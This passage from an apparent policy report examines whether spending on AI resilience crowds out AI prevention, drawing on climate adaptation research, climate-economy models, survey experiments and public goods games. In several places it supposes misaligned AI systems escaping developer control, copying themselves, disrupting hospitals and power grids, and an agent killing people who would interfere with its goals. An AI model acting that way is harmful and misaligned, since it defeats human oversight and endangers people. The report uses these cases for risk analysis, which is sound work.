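Climate researchers disagree about whether mitigation and adaptation are substitutes or complements, partly because they use those terms differently. Watkiss, Benzie and Klein (2015) found in *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation* that much of the economic literature describes them as substitutes, while the scientific literature describes them as complementary policies.

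Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, distinguish three meanings of "complementary". People may call two efforts complementary because it is usually best to use both, or because a greater threat calls for more of both. Simple economic analysis supports both claims. In the stricter technical sense, mitigation and adaptation are complements only if cheaper mitigation would make it best to do more of both. Ingham and colleagues tried a range of models and found that the two are generally substitutes in this sense.

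The same is true in the worked example. If the possible loss doubles to 2,000, the best levels of prevention and resilience both rise from 4.8 to 6.4, so they go together in the everyday sense. If the price of prevention halves instead, the best level of prevention rises to 8.3 and that of resilience falls to 3.6. Advocates may be right that AI policy needs both, but it does not follow that more of one would raise the value of the other.

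Protection and prevention can be complements only if at least one affects how well the other works or what it costs. In climate policy, Ingham and colleagues found that adaptation and mitigation can be complements in the special case where the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation. Kane and Shogren (2000) earlier argued in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy* that policymakers neglect such links, and that understanding them could let policymakers reduce risk further with less money.

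The IPCC's third assessment, which draws on their work, describes two ways that adaptation can affect the cost of mitigation. Policymakers may choose less mitigation because people can adapt, and so spend less on it. Or adaptation may change what a given amount of mitigation costs. Flood defences, for example, change how people use land, which changes local prices. The worked example includes only the first effect. For adaptation and mitigation to be complements, something like the second effect must make mitigation cheaper or more productive.

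Research that makes an AI model's internal workings easier to understand could help with both prevention and emergency response. Developers could use it before release to find models with unintended goals, and emergency teams could use it afterwards to find out what a running system was doing. The research would then make an emergency team less valuable by making emergencies rarer, but more valuable by making the team better at handling them.

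Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000, and an emergency team could avert 10% of that loss. The team's expected value is 2. If prevention research halves the chance of disaster to 1% but also enables the team to avert 40% of the loss, the team's value rises to 4, so the research and the team are complements. If the research raises the team's share only to 15%, the team's value falls to 1.5, and they are substitutes. When prevention halves the chance of disaster, it raises the value of resilience only if it also makes resilience more than twice as effective.

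The same test applies when resilience work helps prevention. Incident reports, for example, might show alignment researchers which failures to study. But if resilience halves the loss from a disaster, each dollar of research must lower the chance of disaster by at least twice as much as before, or its value falls. This is a demanding condition, and an example of resilience work helping research doesn't show that it is met.

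Complementarity can also arise between countries. Ikefuji, Magnus and Sakamoto (2014), in *Adaptation for Mitigation*, model a North and a South in which pollution slows the growth of people's skills and knowledge. They find that aid from the North to improve the South's capacity to adapt can lead both regions to cut pollution.

### Results from climate-economy models

Climate economists have tried to quantify the trade-off with integrated assessment models, in which factories and power plants emit gases, the gases warm the planet, and the warming reduces output. The modeller then searches for the mix of spending that makes people best off over a century or more.

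de Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009), in *AD-DICE*, added adaptation as a separate choice to a well-known model called DICE. They start from the damage that would occur if nobody adapted. Society then chooses a share of it, P, to avoid. The remaining damage is the original damage multiplied by (1 − P), and the cost of adaptation as a share of output is 0.115 × P^3.6. The cost therefore climbs steeply. By this formula, avoiding 15% of the damage costs about 0.01% of world output, avoiding a third costs 0.2%, and avoiding all of it would cost 11.5%. Complete protection is never the best choice.

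In their results, the best level of adaptation ranges from 9% to 45% of the damage and averages 33%. If the world could use only one strategy, adaptation would make people better off than mitigation would. Mitigation yields little in the first 60 years because the climate responds slowly. Adaptation reduces costs more at first, but mitigation later overtakes it. The paper gives the date of this change as 2100 in one place and 2140 in another.

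de Bruin and colleagues draw a warning from this timing. Policymakers who look only at the near future may spend too much on adaptation and too little on mitigation, and later generations would suffer the damage. This is the developer's problem again, with the future in the place of the general public.

Their 33% is not independent evidence of how well adaptation works, because they fitted the model to earlier estimates of adaptation's costs and effects and required adaptation to avoid between 30% and 80% of the damage when carbon dioxide has doubled. They also assumed that the costs and benefits of adaptation fall within the same decade, so adaptation always pays for itself in that decade and never takes money from mitigation. The model therefore leaves out competition for a limited budget, though it can still measure how adaptation lowers the value of mitigation.

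*Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance Between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2010) uses a more detailed model, AD-WITCH, with 12 regions. The model includes three kinds of adaptation: measures that people must build in advance, such as sea walls; measures they can take as needed, such as air conditioning; and research on new methods, such as hardier crops.

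With moderate damage and a strong preference for the present, the best plan cuts emissions by 15% to 19% throughout the century, starting immediately. Adaptation comes later, with spending rising from $2 billion in 2035 to $326 billion in 2060 and nearly $3 trillion in 2100. Mitigation has to start early because it works slowly, while adaptation can wait until the damage is large enough to justify it.

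AD-WITCH also gives direct estimates of crowding out. When adaptation is available, the best level of emissions is 10% higher in 2055 and 30% higher in 2100 than with mitigation alone. In the other direction, total spending on adaptation over the century is 16% higher without mitigation. Bosello and colleagues call the two "strategic complements", meaning only that the best plan uses both, but by these estimates they are substitutes in the technical sense.

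The balance depends heavily on the discount rate, which is how much the modeller marks down future losses each year. $100 of damage 50 years from now counts as $23 today at a constant rate of 3% a year, and as $95 at 0.1%. Bosello and colleagues ran the model with initial rates of 3% and 0.1% and two levels of damage, the higher about twice the lower.

| Damage and initial discount rate | Damage averted by mitigation, 2010–2100 | Damage averted by adaptation, 2010–2100 | Total |
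|---|---|---|---|
| Lower damage, 3% | 10% | 34% | 44% |
| Lower damage, 0.1% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Higher damage, 3% | 9.1% | 53% | 62% |
| Higher damage, 0.1% | 43% | 30% | 73% |

Doubling the damage only slightly changes mitigation's contribution, while a lower discount rate roughly quadruples it. People who seem to disagree about how well adaptation works may therefore be disagreeing about how much weight to give the future.

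Mitigation also looks less valuable when modelers assume that adaptation is very effective. The builders of an earlier model, PAGE, assumed that adaptation could remove 90% of the damage in rich countries and 50% elsewhere. According to Bosello and colleagues, this made adaptation appear to avoid $35 trillion of damage for $3 trillion, which reduced the appeal of mitigation. de Bruin and colleagues consider the estimates unrealistic. A model of AI risk built on optimistic guesses about resilience would be biased against prevention in the same way, and there is far less data to correct it.

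Both AD-DICE and the version of AD-WITCH behind these results assume a single planner who cares about everyone's losses and knows how well each strategy works, so they estimate how much crowding out would be justified, not how much happens. They also leave out sudden, irreversible changes. Bosello and colleagues say mitigation matters most for these changes, because adaptation does nothing to slow the warming. They suggest setting mitigation first, on precautionary grounds and without regard to adaptation, and then using adaptation for the damage that remains. Klein, Watkiss and colleagues (2012), in *Can ‘1°C of climate change adaptation’ replace ‘1°C of mitigation’?*, go further, arguing that such models do not properly account for adaptation and that it is unrealistic to expect adaptation to make up for mitigation that never took place.

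The advice to set the level of prevention first fits AI better than the timetable does. A decision not to release a dangerous model works at once, unlike a cut in emissions, while some resilience takes years to build, such as a power grid that staff can restart by hand. If anything, resilience to AI needs an earlier start than adaptation does in AD-WITCH. But a government could still base its level of prevention on the losses that no resilience could reduce, and refuse to lower that level as its defences improve.

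### Layers that multiply

People worry about extinction risks mostly because nobody could recover from the losses. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the defences against such risks into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild after a global catastrophe. This report uses "resilience" more broadly, to include both the response and resilience layers.

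A risk must get through every layer to cause extinction, so the chance of extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents recovery for good. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%.

Halving any of the three numbers halves the chance of extinction, however large that number was. But cutting one of them by a percentage point would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth for c, a twentieth for g and a fifth for e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which of the three they can halve the most times with the money they have.

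If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and a probability that close to 100% may be very hard to halve. Money for stopping the spread is therefore better spent on deflecting asteroids or storing food. For most risks, though, all three layers of defence (preventing a catastrophe, stopping its spread and surviving it) have some chance of working. Improvements to each layer get more expensive once the cheapest have been made, so a funder with a large budget should pay for all three, while one with little money may do better to concentrate on one.

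This helps explain the dispute over superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect estimate g and e at close to 100% for a misaligned superintelligence and expect them to stay there, so they want to put everything into prevention. People who think access restrictions and emergency shutdowns could cheaply halve g should want to fund those as well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give some support to the pessimists. One of their examples is an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They classify it as an "agency risk", in which something deliberately tries to reach every survivor, and note that such an agent could anticipate people's survival plans.

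The halving rule is consistent with the earlier finding that resilience lowers the value of prevention. Halving e also halves the number of lives that any further work on c would be expected to save, so the layers are substitutes in the ordinary sense, but their relative value stays the same. If a government has a fixed budget for AI risk and someone else halves e for free, the best way to divide that budget between prevention and response does not change. The government's reason to cut prevention is that AI risk as a whole is now smaller, so some of the money may do more good elsewhere.

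Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers. This is a serious omission when studying crowding out. If a new network of shelters halves e, but the sense of safety it creates leads governments to tolerate a doubling of c, the chance of extinction is unchanged and catastrophes are twice as common.

### The break-even displacement rate

The same reasoning applies to spending. Suppose that, at current budgets, another dollar of resilience averts $6 of expected loss and another dollar of prevention averts $10. If each extra dollar of resilience displaces d dollars of prevention, the net gain is 6 − 10d dollars, so more resilience spending helps only while each dollar displaces less than 60 cents of prevention. If it displaces 30 cents, society gains $3. If the whole dollar comes out of the prevention budget, society loses $4.

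In general, the break-even rate is the return on resilience divided by the return on prevention, and it can be well above 1. In the worked example, when the government has spent 13.1 on prevention and nothing on resilience, the next dollar of prevention averts $1 and the first dollar of resilience averts about $14. The break-even rate is therefore about 14, which is why displacing $1.70 of prevention for each dollar of resilience did no harm. The more a society has neglected resilience relative to prevention, the more displacement it can tolerate.

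The calculation counts only losses averted, but displaced money that goes back to taxpayers also has some value to them. Subtracting each dollar spent from its benefit leaves net returns of $5 and $9, which lowers the break-even rate slightly, to 56 cents. The break-even rate falls further as displacement continues, because a government that cuts prevention will usually cut the least useful projects first, and each further cut gives up more benefit. A displacement rate that is acceptable for a small resilience programme may therefore be too high for a large one.

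Uncertainty about resilience matters more. If a dollar of resilience has a 50% chance of averting $6 and a 50% chance of averting nothing, because the system proves too capable for the defences, its expected return is $3. With prevention still averting $10, the break-even rate drops to 30 cents. Doubts about alignment research would push the rate back up, since prevention can fail too. Nobody has measured either return for AI, so people who agree on how much money resilience displaces can still disagree about whether to fund it.

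The same test applies to spending on prevention. With the original returns, a dollar spent on prevention does more good than harm unless it displaces more than $1.67 of spending on resilience.

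## Whether learning about protection weakens public support for prevention

In a democracy, prevention depends on voters' acceptance as well as the government's choice, but the calculations above consider only the government's choice. People who hear that their society can withstand AI failures may see less need for costly limits on developers. For more than a decade, climate researchers have used surveys and field experiments to test whether learning about adaptation similarly weakens support for cutting emissions.

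### Reassurance and alarm

The concern is that people who hear about a protection, such as a flood barrier, will expect a flood to do less harm and so worry less about warming. They would then be less willing to pay now, through taxes or higher prices, to cut emissions. This would be risk compensation by voters. If the barrier works, some fall in support is reasonable, but support may fall by more than the barrier justifies.

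Learning about a protective barrier may not weaken people's support for emission cuts. They may doubt that the barrier will work, or still worry about places that have none. They may also support the cuts for reasons unrelated to their own safety.

Learning about protection could also strengthen support for prevention, an effect that Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, call risk salience. Explaining why a city needs a flood barrier requires describing the flood, so a resident who thought of climate change as remote may picture water in a familiar street, worry more, and support emission cuts. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, likewise write that telling people what adaptation costs might make climate change seem manageable or might make them more sensitive to the problem.

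Both effects can happen at once, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Suppose 50% of the public supports a carbon tax. A description of the coming floods raises support to 56%, and news of a flood barrier then lowers it to 52%. An experiment that compares people who read about both with people who read about neither would find that support rose by two points, even though news of the barrier lowered it by four.

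The effect of learning about protection depends on what people already know about the threat. Announcing a flood barrier both alarms and reassures people who have given floods little thought, but only reassures those who already fear them. A resilience programme for AI could therefore raise support for prevention while the threat is unfamiliar and lower it once people already fear it.

### Experiments on climate adaptation

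Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, found that people who had considered adaptation in their own area were more willing to cut their personal emissions than people who had not, regardless of how strongly they believed in climate change. Carbon News (2014) similarly reported that residents of Wellington, New Zealand, were more willing to change their lifestyles after researchers asked them to imagine what sea-level rise could do to the city.

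Imagining the sea in the city centre mostly means picturing the threat, and information about the threat may be enough by itself to raise concern and support for action. In Victoria University of Wellington's survey *Perceptions of sea-level rise in Wellington City and Kapiti Coast districts* (2012), people who received projections of sea-level rise were generally more concerned and more supportive of action than people who received none, although the effects were usually small.

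Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, separated adaptation from mitigation more carefully. In their first experiment, participants read one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology, which presented it as a way to cope with drought, reduce emissions or improve efficiency. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher political priority than those who read the others, and were keener to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce these results. Neither experiment showed any sign that discussing adaptation reduces support for mitigation. The finding about political priority is more useful than the one about subsidies, because a subsidy for irrigation equipment is an odd test of support for emission cuts.

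In 2014, researchers in Britain gave 800 people a short text about either cutting emissions (mitigation) or preparing for the effects of warming (adaptation). On average, the two texts led to similar attitudes. But people with little prior concern about climate change supported mitigation policies more after reading the adaptation text than after reading the mitigation text. People with a lot of prior concern tended to show the opposite pattern. These differences were weak, and because everyone read one of the two texts, the researchers could not tell whether either text had raised or lowered support.

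The study by Byfuglien and colleagues is closer to a real policy. In early 2023 they surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers and showed some of them a 90-second video about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One version presented cover crops as a way to limit climate change, and the other as a way to protect the farm from it. A third group saw no video. The farmers then rated their support for a national agreement to cut emissions from agriculture.

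Among the 369 farmers who answered that question, 75% of those who had seen the adaptation video were in favour, compared with 54% of those who had seen no video. The video raised average support by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. It also increased concern about the local effects of climate change, as the salience account predicts.

The result is weaker than it looks. Farmers who saw the mitigation video averaged 4.80, which was not significantly different from either the adaptation group's 4.92 or the 4.47 of the group with no video. Any video about farming and climate change might therefore have had much the same effect. Even before the videos, average support for the agreement was 4.8 in the adaptation group and 4.5 in the group with no video. That difference could easily be chance, but it could also account for much of the later gap. When the researchers left out farmers who had strongly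 supported the agreement from the start, the effect shrank to 0.10 points and was no longer significant.

Cover crops are also an unusual kind of protection, because they store carbon in the soil as well as making a farm more resilient. The adaptation video didn't present a substitute for emission cuts, so it gave farmers little reason to relax about emissions.

Byfuglien and colleagues then checked what the farmers did. About half had said they intended to apply for a government subsidy for cover crops that year, but only 16% applied, and the videos made no difference. The study's label, "incentivised", refers to a prize draw for taking part, so farmers' answers about policy had no financial consequences for them.

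Urban and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments in four countries on attitudes to climate change. In two of them, thinking about adaptation beforehand improved attitudes towards mitigation. Thinking about mitigation beforehand had no effect on attitudes towards adaptation, which is some evidence that a focus on prevention does not reduce public support for protection.

Surveys without an experiment also find that people who support one strategy tend to support the other. *Hand in hand* reports that, in samples of 616 and 309 Europeans, people who were willing to cut emissions were usually also willing to prepare for the effects of climate change. People who take the problem seriously will tend to favour anything that helps, so this correlation does not show whether building a sea wall would change their support for emission cuts.

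None of the experiments found that hearing about adaptation lowered average support for mitigation. But most presented the threat and the protection together, so a larger alarming effect could have masked a small reassuring one.

### People who prefer protection

Many Republicans in the United States oppose climate policy but live with hurricanes, wildfires and drought. In *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024. Half answered questions about adapting to extreme weather, and the other half answered the same questions with an added phrase attributing the weather to human-induced climate change. Everyone then answered questions about mitigation.

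Across both halves, support averaged 4.41 on a seven-point scale for adaptation policies such as stricter building codes, and 4.18 for mitigation policies such as a tax on heavy emitters. Most of the gap came from people who had read only about the weather. Their support for adaptation averaged 4.59, compared with 4.23 among those whose questions mentioned climate change. Support for mitigation was almost the same in both halves, at 4.18 and 4.17.

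This is modest evidence against crowding out. If greater support for adaptation reduced support for mitigation, the wording that made adaptation more popular should have made mitigation less popular. But everyone answered the adaptation questions first, so we don't know what these Republicans would have said about mitigation if they hadn't been asked about adaptation.

The published version, *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2026), adds a second experiment that includes Democrats. Democrats preferred mitigation to adaptation, and the wording made no difference to them. Bayes and colleagues conclude that talking about extreme weather could bring Republicans into a coalition for climate action, but risks drawing attention away from the longer-term consequences that Democrats care about.

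Political compromise could favor protection over prevention even if nobody changes their mind about either. If one party wants both strategies and the other will accept only protection, a legislature may pass only protection. This could happen in AI policy if opponents of limits on developers were happy to pay for stronger hospitals and power grids. It would count as crowding out only if the limits would otherwise have passed.

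### Which threat people have in mind

On the salience account, a more vivid threat makes people want more prevention. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, found that this effect depends on the threat. They gave 2,182 people in Germany €10 each to divide between mitigation and adaptation within Germany. Participants could not keep any of the money, and the researchers passed one in ten of the donations on to real projects.

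Before deciding, most participants read about heatwaves, floods and droughts. Some read about Germany in the current decade and others about the whole world up to 2100. Half of each group read that such events might increase slightly, and the other half read that they might increase drastically. The table shows the average amount each group gave to mitigation.

| Subject of the text | Slight increase | Drastic increase |
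|---|---|---|
| Germany, this decade | €5.77 | €5.33 |
| The whole world, up to 2100 | €5.51 | €5.87 |

After alarming news about Germany, participants moved about 44 cents from mitigation to adaptation. After alarming news about the world's future, they moved 36 cents the other way. Heckenhahn and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to match the remedy to the danger, with people favouring local, concrete measures when a threat feels near and concrete, and emission cuts when it feels distant and global. The shift towards adaptation came mainly from older participants and the shift towards mitigation from younger ones, who can expect to live through more of the century.

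Because the €10 was fixed, giving more to adaptation meant giving less to mitigation. In real life, the same frightened people might have wanted to spend more on both. The texts also described dangers without mentioning any protection, so the experiment tests how alarm affects the way people split their support between the two, but provides little evidence about the effect of reassurance.

Other research on nearby threats is mixed. Bayes, Druckman and Molden report some evidence that people who believe extreme weather is harming them personally are more supportive of adaptation in particular. The Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Study suggests conservatives who experience harm from extreme weather* describes a survey of ten American communities in which conservatives who had suffered such harm were more likely to support mitigation too. When Schoenefeld and McCauley (2015) gave 99 Americans local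 information, global information or none, the effect on support for policy was unclear.

For AI, the German result suggests that the content of a resilience campaign matters. A campaign about failing hospital computers may win support for backup systems, while one about a loss of control that spreads across countries may build more support for limits on AI development. Most work on AI resilience is about human misuse, so a typical campaign would probably make people think of scams and cyberattacks, which would give them little reason to support alignment research.

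### Experiments on solar geoengineering

Larger experiments have studied solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. Critics fear that the mere prospect of a quick fix will make people less willing to cut emissions.

Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested whether mentioning solar geoengineering changes engagement with climate mitigation among about 340,000 Facebook users in the United States. They ran adverts for a large environmental organisation and counted how many people responded. In 2018, some users saw an advert that asked whether clean technology could help with climate change and invited them to support sensible policy by "liking" the organisation's page. Others saw a version that named solar geoengineering instead. The response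 rates did not differ significantly. Mentioning geoengineering divided people only in a combative advert about excuses from "Big Oil", where it gained likes among conservatives interested in the environment and lost them among liberals.

A second campaign in 2019 invited about 91,000 users to sign up for a newsletter, and its results look more like crowding out. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after seeing an advert about cutting emissions. The rate was 0.89% for an advert that described solar geoengineering, warned against being distracted by it, and asked for help with cutting emissions. It was 1.25% for an advert that presented geoengineering as a way to avoid emission cuts.

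However, the geoengineering adverts were longer and described something most people had never heard of, so these figures don't show whether people lost interest in cutting emissions or just got bored partway through the advert. When the researchers used the same descriptions to ask for likes, geoengineering did not reduce the response among liberals. Merk and Wagner themselves doubt that such experiments are a good guide to what would happen in a real public debate.

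In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) designed a more careful test. They told 2,284 Americans only that the study was about current topics. Everyone read about abortion, gene editing and one of three other subjects: solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could give the money to a charity from a short list. They could also click on links to real petitions.

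| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about cutting emissions | Read about solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

People who had read about geoengineering did not differ significantly on any of these measures from people who had read about racism. This can happen when a study is too small to detect a difference, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out. They concluded that any change in the share of people giving to a climate charity was smaller than 5 percentage points, and any change in support for the carbon tax was smaller than 0.21 points on the five-point scale.

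The largest difference in the table is between people who read about geoengineering, whose intentions to cut their own emissions averaged 3.25, and people who read about cutting emissions, who averaged 3.45. Both groups had read about the threat, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of reading about the protection. But the text about cutting emissions may have encouraged readers to cut their own, so the gap could come from that encouragement rather than from reassurance in the geoengineering text.

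Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax of $15 per ton, which would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was higher among people who had read a summary of solar geoengineering (68.7%) than among those who had read nothing about it (65.5%).

That difference of 3.2 points is not statistically significant, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about eight. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, it rose to 3.5 points and became significant. But some of the adjustments used opinions about the tax that people gave after reading the summary. If the summary changed those opinions, adjusting for them could distort the result. The evidence for an increase is therefore weak, though a large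 fall looks unlikely.

### What geoengineering can tell us about adaptation

Solar geoengineering differs from a sea wall in ways that push the results in opposite directions. One difference is that geoengineering is itself frightening. Cherry and colleagues suggest that people may have supported the carbon tax because they saw geoengineering as a threat, or because they dislike technological solutions to environmental problems. Sea walls are unlikely to frighten people into demanding lower emissions, so fear of geoengineering could hide a reassuring effect that would appear with an ordinary protection.

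Geoengineering also comes closer to replacing emission cuts, because it would lower the temperature of the whole planet. A sea wall does nothing about heatwaves or failed harvests, so people have less reason to think it solves the problem. On this count, geoengineering experiments should show more crowding out than adaptation experiments. Nobody knows which difference matters more, so it would be a mistake to treat the larger samples as stronger evidence about adaptation.

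Some AI resilience measures, such as a generator in a hospital basement, resemble the sea wall. Others are closer to geoengineering. If a government announced a network of powerful AI systems to watch for misaligned ones, that broad technical solution might alarm people as much as the original problem. The public's reaction to one kind of measure may not predict its reaction to the other well.

### Years of argument

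All these experiments measure the effect of one message, usually within minutes, but public opinion about AI will form over years, from many messages. If ten news stories a year about new defences each lowered support for a testing law by 0.3 points, and nothing restored it, support would fall by three points a year. An experiment that tested one story with a few thousand people would almost certainly miss the 0.3-point drop. The effects could equally fade within days.

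Researchers also write fairer texts than campaigners do. The summary that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo used covered both the risks and the benefits of geoengineering. Someone who wanted to stop a carbon tax would say that the technology made the tax unnecessary, and that message may weaken support for the tax more. Raimi and colleagues (2019), whose experiment Cherry and colleagues discuss, found that reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions when the text presented it as a major solution to climate change, which is the kind of claim a lobbyist would make. This is the clearest case of crowding out among these studies.

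Opponents of mitigation already use adaptation as an argument against it. Busch and Judick (2021), cited by Bayes and colleagues, analysed blog posts by climate-sceptic think tanks in the United States and Germany. They found a growing argument that adaptation should come before mitigation because it avoids the economic cost of cutting emissions. Developers could similarly argue that better defences make limits on AI unnecessary. However, keeping quiet about adaptation would not silence the think tanks, since they opposed mitigation before they took up this argument. It would only deprive other people of information about how to protect themselves.

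In a real debate, supporters of prevention would also respond. They could point out that a backup generator does not stop a misaligned system from copying itself, and people who heard both sides might understand the limits of protection better than people who heard neither. Short experiments leave out this exchange, so they may overstate the effect of a misleading claim as easily as they understate it by not repeating the claim.

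Politicians can weaken prevention even if voters' opinions don't change. Merk and Wagner suggest that crowding out may depend more on what policymakers believe about public opinion, and on organised interests, than on how the public responds to the technology. A minister who wrongly expects voters to care less about prevention after a resilience programme might drop a testing law to avoid a fight over it. Changing how officials talk about resilience wouldn't help in that case, but telling ministers what voters think would.

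### An experiment on AI

An experiment on AI could avoid the main weakness of the adaptation studies by separating news of the threat from news of the protection. Researchers would divide people at random into five groups:

- One group reads about an unrelated subject.
- One reads about a misaligned system that escapes its developer's control and disrupts hospitals and power supplies.
- One reads the same account, followed by an accurate description of a resilience programme, including what it could not prevent.
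- One reads the account followed by a campaigner's version, which says that the programme will keep people safe.
- One reads the account followed by a description of testing before release.

Comparing the group that reads only about the threat with the group that reads only about the unrelated subject would measure alarm. Comparing the threat-only group with the group that also reads the accurate description of the programme would measure reassurance. Comparing the accurate description with the campaigner's version would show how much of the reassurance comes from exaggeration. The group that reads about testing would be asked about money for hospitals and power grids, to find out whether news of prevention lowers support for resilience.

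All participants would then say how worried they are about AI and whether they support a specific law, such as compulsory testing that delays new models by six months and raises the price of AI services. Stating the drawbacks matters because almost anyone will support safety when it has none. Researchers should first ask about funding for prevention and for resilience separately, so that participants can choose more of both, and then ask them to divide a fixed budget. Offering participants the chance to send a message to an elected representative would show whether their opinions lead to action. In the Norwegian study, they mostly did not.

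The experiment would have to be large. If 60% of people support the law after reading about the threat, and news of the programme lowers that to 57%, researchers need about 4,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, or about 21,000 people across five groups. A fall of three points matters because it is enough to defeat a law that has 52% support.

An experiment would be more like a real debate if it repeated the messages over several months and showed some participants replies from the other side. Researchers should also record what people knew about AI risks beforehand. If the messages reassure people who already know about the threat more than they alarm them, support for prevention could fall as the public becomes better informed, even if the first resilience campaigns raised it.

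## Whether groups with a private way out prevent less

Even a government whose voters want prevention may prefer to leave it to other countries. If one country stops its developers from building a dangerous system, every country is safer, including those that gave up nothing. But if every country leaves prevention to the others for this reason, nobody prevents anything. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Private protection could make it worse, because a country that has secured its own networks has less to gain from any country's restraint.

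### A payoff table for two countries

Suppose countries A and B each expect to lose $12 billion to misaligned AI systems. Either could restrain its own developers, which would cost it $8 billion in lost business and reduce each country's expected loss from AI by $6 billion. The table uses these invented figures to show each country's total cost in billions of dollars.

| | B restrains its developers | B does not |
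|---|---|---|
| A restrains its developers | A pays 8, B pays 8 | A pays 14, B pays 6 |
| A does not | A pays 6, B pays 14 | A pays 12, B pays 12 |

A and B each pay $2 billion less by not restraining their own developers, whatever the other does. If neither restrains them, each pays $12 billion, rather than the $8 billion each would pay under an enforceable agreement that both restrain their developers.

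Now suppose that either country can spend $3 billion on private protection that halves its remaining loss. If neither restrains its developers, both will buy it, and each will pay $9 billion in total. An agreement would then save each country only $1 billion, which may not be worth the work of negotiating and policing it. A country that has already bought protection would refuse to sign, because it can't recover the $3 billion and staying out would cost it a further $6 billion, compared with $8 billion for joining.

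Private protection can still be worth having. It saves each country $3 billion if there was never going to be an agreement, and costs each $1 billion if it prevents an agreement that would have succeeded. With these figures, the countries are better off with protection unless an agreement had more than a 75% chance of success without it.

### Games with private protection

Economists and psychologists study such choices in laboratory games played for small sums of real money. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) compares the choice to that of coastal villagers who can build a dam around the whole village or around their own houses. The village dam stands for prevention here, because it protects everyone, including people who paid nothing.

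In each round, four players had an average of 90 units each and kept what they had not spent only if they were protected. They could protect the whole group by raising 180 units, or 45 each. In some rounds but not others, a player could instead buy private protection for between 45 and 75 units.

When players could not buy private protection, 78% of groups raised the money. Fewer groups succeeded as private protection became cheaper. When it cost 45 units, no group whose members had equal budgets raised the money, and 93% of the players in those groups protected themselves.

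At that price, private protection cost no more than a fair share of the group's solution, so abandoning the group wasted nothing. *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) found waste at higher prices in a similar game. When private protection cost the same as a fair share, 99% of players solved the problem alone, and when it cost twice as much, 80% solved it together. Groups typically cooperated only if private protection cost more than about 1.7 times the fair share. Waste was greatest at intermediate prices, where some players paid for the group's solution while others paid for their own.

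People who buy private protection gain nothing further from what the others contribute, so they are not free-riding. They may fear that the others will contribute too little. Gross and De Dreu found that players' generosity in a separate task did not predict how much those players spent on protecting themselves. If fear is the main motive, some of the people who buy protection might cooperate once they were sure that others would too.

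An earlier game offers some support for this. In *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2009) asked students in Cape Town to play national policymakers in groups of four. Each player chose once whether to spend a fixed budget on mitigation or adaptation. If nobody mitigated, a disaster was certain. Each player who mitigated lowered the chance of disaster by 17.5 percentage points, so it fell to 30% if all four did. In the milder version, a disaster left players who had adapted with 58 of their 100 rand and players who had mitigated with 20. A group did best if everyone mitigated, because each player could then expect to earn 76 rand, compared with 58 if everyone adapted. But any one player could expect to earn more by adapting.

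Only 26.5% mitigated, and a more damaging disaster did not significantly change that share. Afterwards, about 60% said they would mitigate if they believed the other three players would. They earned nothing for these answers, which probably exaggerate their willingness. In the milder version, 47% said they would mitigate even if nobody else did, although only 28% had done so.

The mitigation rate is low for a game of this kind. Hasson and colleagues suggest that players may have seen adaptation as a respectable strategy, not just a refusal to cooperate. But every group had the option to adapt, so the game can't show that this option reduced mitigation. The study was also small. The paper reports 144 participants, but the results cover only 64.

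### When only some can afford protection

Countries differ in what they can spend on defence. Gross and colleagues also tested groups in which two players had 120 units each and two had 60. When private protection was cheapest, 26% of these groups still raised the money to protect everyone, so some richer players must have contributed even though they could have protected themselves. But many richer players contributed nothing and left the poorer ones to make up the shortfall. The poorer players were also the most likely to lose everything.

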